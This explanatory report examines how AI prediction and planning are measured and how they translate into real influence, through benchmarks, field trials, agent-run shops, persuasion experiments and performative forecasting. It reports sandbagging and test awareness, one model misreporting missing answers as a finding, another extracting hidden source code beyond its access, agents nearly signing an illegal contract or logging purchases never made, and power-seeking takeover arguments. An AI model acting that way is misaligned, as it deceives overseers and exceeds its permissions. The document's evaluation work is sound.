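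Comparing systems on a single dimension is safer. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 in planning and the next best system scored 2.37, while their factual knowledge differed much less. This suggests that planning can improve faster than other abilities. The other five systems were smaller or older, and none of the six is among today's strongest, so current models may not share their weaknesses.

### From scores to useful work

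Epoch also tests models on its own work, such as designing graphics, building data tools and planning research. In October 2026, six models each attempted 11 tasks once, with roughly the context a new employee would get and no human help. Each score is the share of the requirements for human work that the output met. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. They stress that this is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those outputs from a person.

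In one of the failures, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment that gave the models it was studying so few tokens that 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models. On Causal Discovery Bench, the same model ran controlled experiments without being told to, but the simulator there sets up each experiment correctly. A high score on that benchmark evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will notice a fault in its own experimental setup.

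In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were nearly tied at the top of the ECI, but Fable 5.2 averaged 82% on Epoch's tasks and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task.

With only 11 tasks, some of the 17-point gap could be luck. If the difference between the two models had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, the average difference would have a standard error of about 7.5 points. The gap would then be a little over twice that, which is reasonable evidence of a real difference on work like Epoch's.

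It is much weaker evidence about other work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance, but found it bad at software engineering. A general index probably helps predict useful work across a wide range of models, but when two models score close together, a buyer should test them on samples of the buyer's own work.

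### What can push a score away from true capability

**Too little reasoning or poor tools.** Limited reasoning and poor tools can make a system look less capable than it is, as the standard harness did with GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. They can also distort comparisons, because even the lowest reasoning settings in ForecastBench-Sim allowed some models more computation than others. A score that keeps rising as the evaluator allows more reasoning or adds tools is a sign of this problem. Evaluators should report scores at several settings, with the cost of each. If the score levels off, it is more likely to be near the limit of what the system can do.

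**Deliberate underperformance.** A system might do badly on purpose, for example because it expects a high score to lead to restrictions. The ECI and capability profiles both treat failure as inability, so they would record a less capable system. A score far below chance is a strong sign of deliberate failure. On 100 questions with four options each, guessing would produce ten or fewer correct answers less than once in 1,000 tests. But a system could avoid detection this way by aiming for a mediocre score. Failing easy questions while passing harder ones of the same kind is also suspicious, though uneven skills can look similar. A better check is to give the system a reason to do well, or train it briefly on a few correct answers, and then test it on new questions. A large jump suggests that it already had the ability. The report should include the scores from before and after.

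**Awareness of being tested.** A system that suspects it is being tested may score higher or lower as a result. It may try harder, behave more cautiously or, like Claude Fable 5.2 on Vending-Bench 2, treat ordinary events as traps. Its written reasoning sometimes shows this suspicion, but not always. Comparing the attempts that mention a test with those that don't can mislead in the same way as the hospital's records, because a strange or difficult task may raise suspicion and also lower the score. The evaluator should instead choose at random which attempts contain obvious signs of a test, then report the difference in scores and how often the system mentioned being tested.

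**Training on similar tasks.** Developers can train models for particular benchmarks, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do so more aggressively. The usual sign is a drop in scores on new tasks that require the same skill, beyond what any difference in difficulty would explain. To check for prior knowledge, Epoch tested models on the strategy game *Slay the Spire*, which is nearly ten years old, and on its 2026 sequel. GPT-6 Astra won 17% of games at the original's hardest setting and 35% at the sequel's. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but a model that depended on memorized advice would probably have done badly in the new game. Evaluators should report scores on familiar and new versions separately, along with any known training on similar tasks. (Leaked answers are a separate problem and need their own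 checks.)

### A reporting checklist

- **System:** the exact model, harness, tools and reasoning setting, with the cost per attempt and results at other settings.
- **Comparisons:** a simple baseline, a relevant human group and the model's general index score.
- **Uncertainty:** the number of independent tasks, the number of attempts at each, and an interval for the result.
- **Familiarity:** the model's training cut-off, the dates of the tasks, and scores on new or renamed versions.
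- **Effort and awareness:** results with and without obvious signs of a test, and after any attempt to draw out hidden ability.
- **Grading:** who or what graded the answers, what counted as success, and how the score treats cheating.

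## Measuring effects outside the test

A system can do very well on a test and still change little once people use it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomized trial in which GPT-4 alone scored 92% on written diagnostic cases. Doctors scored 76% with access to it and 74% without, a difference that chance could easily explain.

A system's influence is the difference its outputs or actions make to events, compared with what would have happened without them. For an outcome Y, such as the share of correct diagnoses, the average effect is

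E[Y | do(use the system)] − E[Y | do(don't use it)]

This comparison can mislead in the same way as the one for the hospital's drug. Clinics that buy an AI system may be richer or better staffed than clinics that don't. Choosing at random which clinics get the system removes such differences, except those due to chance.

### What AI changed in breast screening

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) describes a Swedish trial that does this well. The trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to standard or AI-supported breast screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every scan. In AI-supported screening, an AI system determined whether one or two radiologists read each scan, and helped them find suspicious areas.

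The trial tests a simple kind of prediction, how likely a woman is to have cancer now. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each woman's scans without AI. The trial measures the AI system, the radiologists and the rule for sharing out scans together, so it doesn't show how well the AI system would do alone.

| Outcome | With AI | Without AI | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 | Yes (p = 0.002) |
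| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% | Yes (p = 0.031) |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 | No (p = 0.41) |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% | No (p = 0.88) |

The AI group also needed 44% fewer readings by radiologists, according to Sánchez.

The main outcome was interval cancers, which are found after a clear screening and before the next one. The trial aimed to show that AI didn't raise their rate by more than 20%. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial narrowly met its aim. The result doesn't show that AI reduced interval cancers. Like many of the most important outcomes, interval cancers are rare, which makes differences hard to detect. If the true rates are 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women, an 80% chance of detecting the difference would take about 590,000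 women in each group, 11 times as many as took part.

The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% is real, but it is easy to misread. The share of cancers found at screening is

found at screening ÷ (found at screening + interval cancers)

With AI, the share is 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. If interval cancers had stayed at 1.76, it would still have risen to 78.4%, so most of the improvement comes from finding more cancers at screening rather than from the drop in interval cancers.

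AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by 0.21 per 1,000. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives a 95% interval of −0.28 to 0.70 for this fall, so even the largest fall in that range is half the number of extra cancers found. The next screening would probably have found some of the other extra cancers, and finding them earlier may make treatment easier. Others might never have caused harm and would be overdiagnosed. The trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

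Using AI can also affect the comparison group's performance. Sánchez cites a before-and-after study of colonoscopy, an exam of the bowel. After doctors had used AI routinely, their detection rate for precancerous growths without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. If AI caused that fall, comparing the same doctors with and without AI would exaggerate its benefit. The study had no randomized control group, so something else may have caused the fall.

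### Hurricane forecasts

The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) issues an official forecast for each storm every six hours, looking up to five days ahead. After the season it measures how far each forecast position was from the storm's actual position. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, convert this error into a skill score:

skill = 100% × (baseline error − forecast error) ÷ baseline error

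The baseline is a program that uses only how past storms behaved and how the present one is moving. In the Atlantic in 2025, the official forecast was off by 53 nautical miles on average at 48 hours. Its skill was 72%, meaning its error was 72% smaller than the baseline's, so the baseline was off by about 190 nautical miles.

Google DeepMind's AI model did slightly better than the official forecast up to 72 hours ahead in the Atlantic, and better from 48 to 120 hours ahead in the eastern Pacific. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that by early September 2026, the model's errors in predicting storms' paths were up to 30% smaller at five days. It only kept pace in predicting storms' strength. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts of storms from 2023 and 2024 were as accurate as earlier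 models' two-day forecasts.

This is strong evidence of skill at unconditional forecasting, because it compares AI with some of the world's best forecasters on the same storms. It doesn't measure how much AI improved the official forecast, since the forecasters were already using AI. According to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), the NHC began using AI models in its operations in June 2025. In 2026 it added DeepMind's AI to some of the combined forecasts that its specialists consult. The specialists then decide which models best fit a given storm, and blend them.

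Comparing the official forecast with earlier years doesn't isolate AI's contribution either. In the eastern Pacific, official errors in 2025 were 25% to 30% below the five-year average at 60 hours and beyond. But the baseline program's errors were also 5% to 15% lower at most lead times, which suggests the storms were easier to predict. If official errors fell by 27% and the baseline's by 10%, the improvement after allowing for easier storms would be about 19%, and AI is only one possible cause of that. A fairer test would have a second team forecast the same storms, without its forecasts being used for public warnings. A coin toss before each forecast would decide whether that team sees the AI models.

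Someone planning an evacuation needs a forecast that is steady as well as accurate on average. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's forecasts had the smallest average error but shifted back and forth from one run to the next, while the official forecast moved steadily east. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the National Hurricane Center (NHC), thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner than DeepMind's. The NHC knowingly gives up some accuracy for this steadiness.

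The NHC's own figures for 2025 show that at least one individual model matched or beat the official forecast of storms' paths at several lead times. The NHC's science officer therefore goes too far in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* when he describes the official forecast as more skilful than any individual model. He is right, though, to warn against judging a model by one storm. DeepMind's model correctly pointed to the Florida Panhandle for Hurricane Isaias in October 2026 while conventional models pointed to Louisiana (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*), but conventional models have done better on other storms.

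There is much weaker evidence that the forecasts changed what happened to people. Google DeepMind credits its model with helping Jamaica evacuate people before Hurricane Melissa in 2025, and the head of the island's weather service said that early evacuation saves lives. Both claims are probably right, but nobody knows how many people would have left without the model's forecasts.

### Do people act on forecasts?

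Researchers can randomly withhold a seasonal forecast that most farmers would never otherwise receive, though nobody would do this with a hurricane warning. J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India* describes a 2022 trial in which researchers gave a forecast of the monsoon's arrival to farmers in 100 randomly chosen villages and compared them with farmers in 100 others. The forecast came from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Research. The trial measures the value of a good forecast, whether or not AI produced it.

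Farmers who learned from a forecast that the rains would come later than they expected planted 22% less land, while those who learned that the rains would come earlier planted 21% more. Farmers who had expected the right date changed nothing. If the three groups were equally large, the average change would be almost zero, and an evaluator who looked only at the average would conclude that farmers had ignored the forecast. Evaluators can avoid this mistake by recording what people believe before they see the forecast.

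The forecast also raised food consumption by 7%. Its effect on profits is uncertain, partly because floods ruined many crops. But in a trial in Maharashtra that the Innovation Commission (2025) describes, text messages with weather and market information did not change farmers' behaviour.

India has since sent AI forecasts of the monsoon to about 38 million farmers. Agri Times reports that 31% to 52% of farmers in surveys said they had adjusted their planting, but it mentions no comparison group, and farmers adjust their plans every year. A randomized trial in the state of Odisha is better designed, but its scope is narrower. *Experimental study of Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination (Round 1)* (Harigaya, 2025) describes how farmers in 57 areas received the forecast by voice call, while farmers in 60 others did not. Both groups could get forecasts by text message, so the trial can measure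 only the effect of adding calls, not the effect of the AI forecast itself. PxD's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India* lists the experiment as completed but gives no results.

### Turning $35 into $2 million

We can easily estimate what a trading account would hold without the system, because $35 left alone is still about $35, but it is hard to tell whether the system's results come from skill or luck.

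Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that the founder of the forecasting company Preseen claims his AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. The claim is about unconditional forecasting and deciding how much to bet. It compares the AI with the other traders, whose bets set the prices.

In a fair game, no betting strategy changes the average final balance, which stays at $35. If p is the chance of ending with $2 million, then

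p × $2,000,000 ≤ $35

so p is at most about 1 in 57,000, and fees make it smaller still. How impressive that is depends on how many people tried. If 1,000 people each began with $35, the chance that luck alone would make at least one of them a millionaire twice over is at most 1.7%. With 57,000 people, it could be as high as 63%. The count should include everyone who would have told such a story if they had won, and any other accounts the founder opened.

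The calculation also holds only if the $35 was all the money that went in. If the founder had planned to add $20,000 along the way, the limit would be 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 57,000, and a few dozen attempts could easily produce one such success. A complete record of deposits, withdrawals and trades would settle this. The claim rests on the founder's word, which the post's author believes.

Skill could produce such a gain. Suppose an AI system finds contracts that cost 50 cents and have a 60% chance of paying $1. If it stakes a fifth of its balance each time, which maximizes long-run growth, the balance typically grows by 2% per bet. At that rate, it would grow 57,000-fold after about 540 bets, or two to three a day for seven months. A large account can't keep growing this fast, because a trader can put only a few thousand dollars into many of these markets before the price moves. The founder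 doesn't expect to repeat the gain, since his AI has already taken most of the easy profits and rivals now compete for the rest.

A second company, FutureSearch, claims to be beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed not to depend on the market's direction. If such a portfolio's annual return typically varied by 15 percentage points, a 25-point lead after one year would be 1.7 standard deviations from zero. That would be suggestive evidence of skill if the portfolio was chosen in advance, but much weaker evidence if it became known because it did well.

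Public contests are better evidence because the organizers record every entry, including the losing ones. Preseen's bot beat all the human entrants in Market Pulse, a finance tournament run by Metaculus. But entrants submit forecasts and don't have to find someone to trade with, so winning doesn't prove that a system can make money. To prove that, a company would have to name a trading account in advance, trade for a fixed period, and let an auditor publish the result even if the account lost money.

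### Businesses run by agents

Project Vend tests planning, execution and learning in a real business, where customers can do things a simulation's designer didn't anticipate. In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put an agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent chose the products, set prices and answered customers, while Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves and acted as the wholesaler.

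The agent lost money. Anthropic reports that it was offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, and didn't take the offer. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and for a time told customers to send money to an account that didn't exist. When an employee questioned the 25% staff discount because 99% of the shop's customers were staff, the agent announced that it would end discounts, but within days it was offering them again.

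Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that in the second phase, weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared as the business expanded to New York and London. The agent ran on newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It could always see what it had paid for its stock, and it had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer.

The improvement can't be credited to the models alone, because other things changed at the same time. The customers, who were Anthropic employees, had grown tired of pressing for discounts, and Anthropic had added a second agent as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and Anthropic suspects the business may have become profitable despite the chief executive agent.

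People still did a lot of the work. They delivered goods and stacked shelves, and the agent had to check with a person before making a purchase. People also corrected its mistakes. The agents were ready to sign a contract for onions at a fixed future price, which US law forbids, until an employee stopped them. The shopkeeper also tried to hire a security guard for less than the minimum wage. The accounts should include this help. A shop that makes $500 a week but needs ten hours of unpaid help, worth $60 an hour, loses $100 a week.

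Andon Labs has since moved on to larger businesses. At Andon Market in San Francisco, an agent called Luna received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna hired staff, but made scheduling mistakes and placed large unnecessary orders, including one for candles (Bloomberg, *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles*, 2026). Early sales were only about $2,000. Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

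Lukas Petersson, who runs Andon Labs, is much more positive about the original vending machine. He told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, that he doubted people could do much better. None of these projects included a similar shop run by a person, so we can't tell whether he is right. A better experiment would randomly assign ten of 20 similar machines to an agent and the other ten to human managers, and charge both groups for every hour of help.

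Agents also perform worse when many people make requests at once. About 25 journalists at *Fortune* tested an agent called Vendo by asking it to buy supplies for a conference. It lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it hadn't made, and then bought everything the night before the conference. The goods arrived just in time, so a test that checked only the final result would have missed these problems.

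Petersson advises large companies to let an AI system run a "shadow copy" of the business alongside the real one. This is a cheap way to find obvious mistakes. But nobody carries out the shadow company's decisions, so customers never react to its prices, and its profits are only forecasts. To measure the system's effect, a company would have to let it make real decisions in some randomly chosen branches.

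### Improvements in the laboratory

In a closed-loop experiment, a model proposes a change to a laboratory procedure, receives the result and revises its proposal. This combines causal forecasting, choosing experiments and learning from results. The natural comparison is with the original procedure, but a better result is weak evidence that a change works, because noise alone can produce an apparent improvement. If repeated measurements of the same procedure typically vary by 10%, and a model tries 100 changes that make no real difference, the best of them will appear to improve the result by about 25%. Measuring that change and the original procedure again, side by side, would show that the improvement was noise.

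The model may contribute little even to a real improvement, since trying enough random changes also finds some good ones. A test should therefore compare the loop with random proposals and a standard search program, using the same equipment and number of measurements for each. In the test described earlier, on 36 sets of laboratory measurements, a language model's revisions did no better than random ones.

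People's contribution to the work is easy to overlook. They choose the goal, prepare the materials, fix the equipment and decide which failed runs to repeat. A skilled technician may also correct a bad instruction without recording it, and the model then gets the credit. Laboratories can guard against this by mixing the model's proposals with those from the search program and not telling staff which is which. They should also record every human correction, because a 40% improvement after two corrections is a very different result from the same improvement after 200.

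## How far prediction and planning lead to influence

A system's influence depends on what it has access to as well as on its skill. Project Vend's agent, for example, had to check with a person before making a purchase. Without that rule, it could have changed more in the shop, for better or worse, even if its planning were no better. Researchers have proposed formal measures that help separate access from skill.

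### Measuring potential influence

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure called empowerment in 2005. It describes how much influence an agent could have, not how much it has had. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the idea, defines it as the greatest amount of information that an agent's actions A can carry to its own later observations O:

empowerment = max I(A; O), over all ways of choosing A

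Here I(A; O) is the number of bits by which seeing O reduces uncertainty about A.

Suppose an agent can order from any of four suppliers, each of which sends a different product. The delivery shows which order the agent placed, so the agent's empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If a manager blocks two of the suppliers, empowerment falls to log₂ 2, or 1 bit, although the agent is as skilled as before. If the remaining two suppliers also each send the other's product 11% of the time, empowerment falls to about half a bit.

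Ignorance can have the same effect as a block. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes objective empowerment, the control an agent could have in principle, from subjective empowerment, the control it believes it has. If an agent wrongly thinks two of the four suppliers have closed, its objective empowerment is 2 bits and its subjective empowerment is 1 bit. A better world model would correct that mistake but wouldn't remove the manager's block.

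Empowerment counts distinguishable outcomes and ignores how much they matter. An agent that picks one of four flavours of crisps has 2 bits, while one that can shut down a power station has only 1. A measure called POWER, from Turner and colleagues' *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), takes value into account. It builds on the average optimal value, which *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines as

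average optimal value of state s = E[best value achievable from s under goal R], averaged over many possible goals R

Suppose a goal gives each of the four products a random value between 0 and 1. The best of four is worth 0.8 on average and the best of two is worth 0.67. Blocking two suppliers therefore halves the agent's empowerment but lowers its average optimal value by only a sixth.

Both figures assume that the agent always finds the best product. An agent that can't tell the products apart gets 0.5 on average, however many suppliers it has. One that finds the best of four half the time and otherwise picks at random gets 0.65, slightly less than an agent that always picks the better of two.

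### The case that skill brings access

A capable agent might persuade the manager to lift the block, or find a way around it, even though the block looks fixed in this example. If so, better prediction and planning could bring much more influence than the example suggests.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) lists six abilities that could make an AI system very powerful. One is strategizing, which covers planning and forecasting, and others include hacking and social manipulation. In Bostrom's account, a system that could raise its own intelligence could use that ability to acquire the others.

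Joe Carlsmith, also a philosopher, gives planning a more exact role in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He focuses on systems that use a model of the world to make and carry out plans. These systems also have what he calls strategic awareness, meaning that the model represents what gaining or keeping power would make possible. Such a system could work out that money, computing power and staying switched on would help with almost any goal, and might then seek them even if nobody asked it to.

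Turner and colleagues proved that, in their mathematical setting, states with more options have more POWER, their measure of an agent's ability to achieve a range of goals. They also proved that keeping options open tends to be optimal across many possible goals. These results describe agents that choose perfectly, so they don't show that a trained language model would behave this way. But some models already find access that nobody meant to give them, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it extracted hidden source code in METR's tests.

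Carlsmith also treats influence as uncertain. He estimated a 40% chance that, if AI systems sought power in harmful ways on a large scale, this would permanently disempower humanity.

### The case that people can keep skill and power apart

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing. But in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that people can stop capable systems from acquiring too much power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They write that people became powerful more through tools than through better brains, and that AI is another such tool. The relevant comparison is therefore between an AI system and people who use AI.

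They also predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They think much of the error in both areas is unavoidable and people already perform close to the limit.

The 2026 results are consistent with the forecasting prediction so far. The best AI systems have roughly matched, but not outperformed, superforecasters on ForecastBench and a team of professionals on FutureEval. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response, describes the essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion as "now-falsified or soon-to-be falsified". For forecasting, "now-falsified" would be premature. But we would also expect these results if AI systems were partway through a rise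 to well above human level, so they don't yet favour either side.

### How much better could a forecaster be?

A 2010 study that Daniel Reeves co-authored found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on American football games and 6% on film revenues, which supports the idea of a low ceiling on forecasting accuracy. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, an August 2026 essay from the blog Astral Codex Ten, replies that sports leagues work hard to keep games unpredictable, for example by capping what teams can spend on players. On Metaculus questions, which are mostly geopolitical, professionals beat a constant 50% by 0.13 Brier points, about three times the markets' margin in the football data.

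The essay then estimates where AI forecasters might level off, on a scale where professionals score about 35 and perfect foresight scores 100. Three rough analogies, including one to the progress of chess programs after they overtook people, give limits of 56, 65 and 85. If a market gave an event a 50% chance and it happened, forecasters at those levels would have given it 54%, 56% and 62% on average.

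These gains are larger than they sound. If the forecasts are well calibrated, an average probability of 54% on events that happen implies a Brier score of 0.23 on such questions, compared with 0.25 for the market. An average of 62% implies 0.19. Even the smaller improvement, 0.02, exceeds the gap between the best AI system and superforecasters on ForecastBench in early 2026. However, the analogies are guesswork, and the essay gives only 70% odds that AI will go far beyond the best people.

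Astral Codex Ten's earlier post treats forecasting as a test of the wider dispute. If AI forecasting levels off near the best human forecasters, Narayanan and Kapoor may also be right about persuasion and research, at least for the near future. *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* objects that this gives them too much credit. This is a good objection because a limit on predicting elections may come from how unpredictable elections are, in which case it would be little evidence of how good a system could become at hacking or engineering.

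### What the persuasion experiments found

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest test of AI against skilled persuaders. British participants rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. A control group chatted about a non-political topic.

| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
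|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. Many of them later practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, but they still trailed it by 4.1 points.

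The AI's advantage came from the amount it wrote. It replied almost instantly with 294 words on average, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6. That interval is narrow enough to be good evidence that the two performed about equally under these limits.

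The limited AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 37 for the unlimited one. Across people and models, persuasion was more closely related to the total number of claims than to the number of accurate ones. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a partner had made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of that partner's claims that were inaccurate.

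In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. The conversations were in text, which may suit the AI better than the canvassers, who lose any advantage they get from meeting donors in person.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months.

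These results weaken the reasoning behind Narayanan and Kapoor's persuasion prediction. If world-champion debaters were close to the limit of persuasion, a model shouldn't have been able to exceed their effect by more than half. But the results don't refute the prediction as worded, because agreeing with a policy requires no personal sacrifice. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay had already dismissed an earlier test in which people gave up a £20 bonus to charity, on the grounds that people often give voluntarily.

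Other experiments also found that conversations with AI can persuade people. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects on political behaviour as well as on attitudes. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), every model tested persuaded people about immigration more than a video of a human advocate did. That comparison is less informative because the video lasted at most a minute, while the typical chat had seven turns.

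### Persuasion in ordinary use

All these participants had agreed to a conversation with a persuader. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion on people who were using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot, had people use it for four weeks, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's view on universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

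| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes, in standard deviations (SD) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% interval for the shift in support | −1.6 to 3.7 points | 16.9 to 24.9 points |

Velez and colleagues conclude that persuasive conversations rarely arise on their own. After five weeks, a third of the first group had seen the chatbot mention basic income. The share reached 60% only after the researchers added suggested topics and an economics story to the site.

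Most of the gap remains even after accounting for the people who never saw the policy mentioned. If the hidden persuasion affected only the 60% who saw a mention, its effect on them was about 0.057 SD (0.034 ÷ 0.6), less than a sixth of the open conversation's effect. Under its instructions, the chatbot could mention the policy only in passing and at most once per conversation, and a passing mention seems to persuade far less than a whole discussion.

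The comparison also favours the open conversation because the researchers measured its effect immediately afterwards. If that effect faded as much as in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, about 0.05 SD would remain after ten months.

A small effect could still matter if it reached enough people. One percentage point among ten million users is 100,000 people, and a persuader would need about 476,000 open conversations to change as many minds. But the interval around that one-point estimate includes zero, and Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because few people have firm views on it. Voters in an election would probably be harder to persuade, and a company that tried this would risk users noticing.

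Narayanan has continued to defend the general framework. In his July keynote at a machine-learning conference, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), he called it correct and useful unless something like recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up their own development, breaks the pattern. Neither prediction is among the three arguments he lists for the talk. He made his case again in October on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026).

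### What else stands between skill and influence

Slow feedback limits systems that have to learn from the world. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AlphaZero, which learned chess in hours by playing itself, with self-driving cars, which took over two decades because each round of real driving had to be safe. They also describe a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in testing but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which gave away part of the answer. A system that plans better can learn more from each trial, but it can't shorten a five-year drug study to a week.

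Permissions limit what a system can do with what it knows. Under the principle of least privilege, which Narayanan and Kapoor borrow from computer security, an agent gets only the access its task requires. They concede that having a person approve every action usually fails, because the person starts approving actions without checking them or the company loses business to a less careful rival. They prefer audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs.

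Competition and a lack of money limit even a system with full permissions, as the trader who made $2 million on Kalshi found once the easy profits ran out. Competition also limits persuasion, since much of the effect should cancel out if two campaigns use equally good models to reach the same voters. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that influence could then pass to the companies that supply the models, because they decide which positions their models will argue for.

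Advice also has no effect if people don't trust it. Astral Codex Ten's author asked two AI forecasters how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow AI, a cause his movement works for, and got answers of 1% and 2.2%. He decided that the forecasters weren't good at this kind of question and kept hoping. He may have been right, but his reaction shows how easily people can set aside an unwelcome forecast, even from a system they admire.

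Low cost could still give AI more influence than human forecasters, even if it is no more accurate. One of those systems answered another of his questions in five minutes for $8, while a human team might take weeks and charge tens of thousands of dollars. At that price, forecasts can inform many decisions for which nobody would hire a team.

### Forecasts that change their own outcome

A widely trusted forecaster can influence events just by publishing a forecast. Researchers call this performative prediction, and a bank run is a simple example. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if its customers stay calm and a 90% chance if they rush to withdraw their money, and that they rush whenever the forecaster puts the risk above 30%. Forecasts of 5% and 90% would then both be accurate, because the first keeps customers calm and the second starts a run. The forecaster would look equally well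 calibrated either way, even though publishing the 90% forecast makes the bank much more likely to fail.

*Performative Prediction* (2023) traces the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who thought it made economic forecasting impossible. In 1954, Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon replied that a forecast can, in principle, equal the outcome it causes. Such a forecast is called a fixed point, and the bank has two of them.

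Scoring rules that normally reward honesty can fail here. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) describes a simple case in which the true probability drifts towards the forecast:

new probability = α × forecast + (1 − α) × original probability

Suppose α is 0.5 and another bank has a 60% chance of failing. An honest forecast of 60% leaves that chance unchanged and has an expected Brier score of 0.24. A forecast of 100% raises the chance to 80% and has a lower, and so better, expected score of 0.20. A forecaster who cares only about the Brier score should therefore forecast 100%, even though this makes the failure more likely.

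*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for yes-or-no questions where the forecast's influence is bounded, a different scoring rule can bring the highest-scoring forecast as close to a fixed point as desired. No rule can do this in general for more than two outcomes. Even where such a rule exists, it rewards forecasts for being accurate once published, so it gives the forecaster no reason to prefer the fixed point that saves the bank.

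Some forecasts have no fixed point, meaning that no prediction stays accurate once people respond to it. In an example from *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), a government imposes social distancing if a forecast puts the chance of many Covid-19 cases above 50%, and distancing prevents them. A high forecast therefore leads the government to prevent the cases, while a low one lets them happen, so both are wrong. The remedy is to forecast cases separately with and without distancing, since the correct answers don't depend on what the forecaster says.

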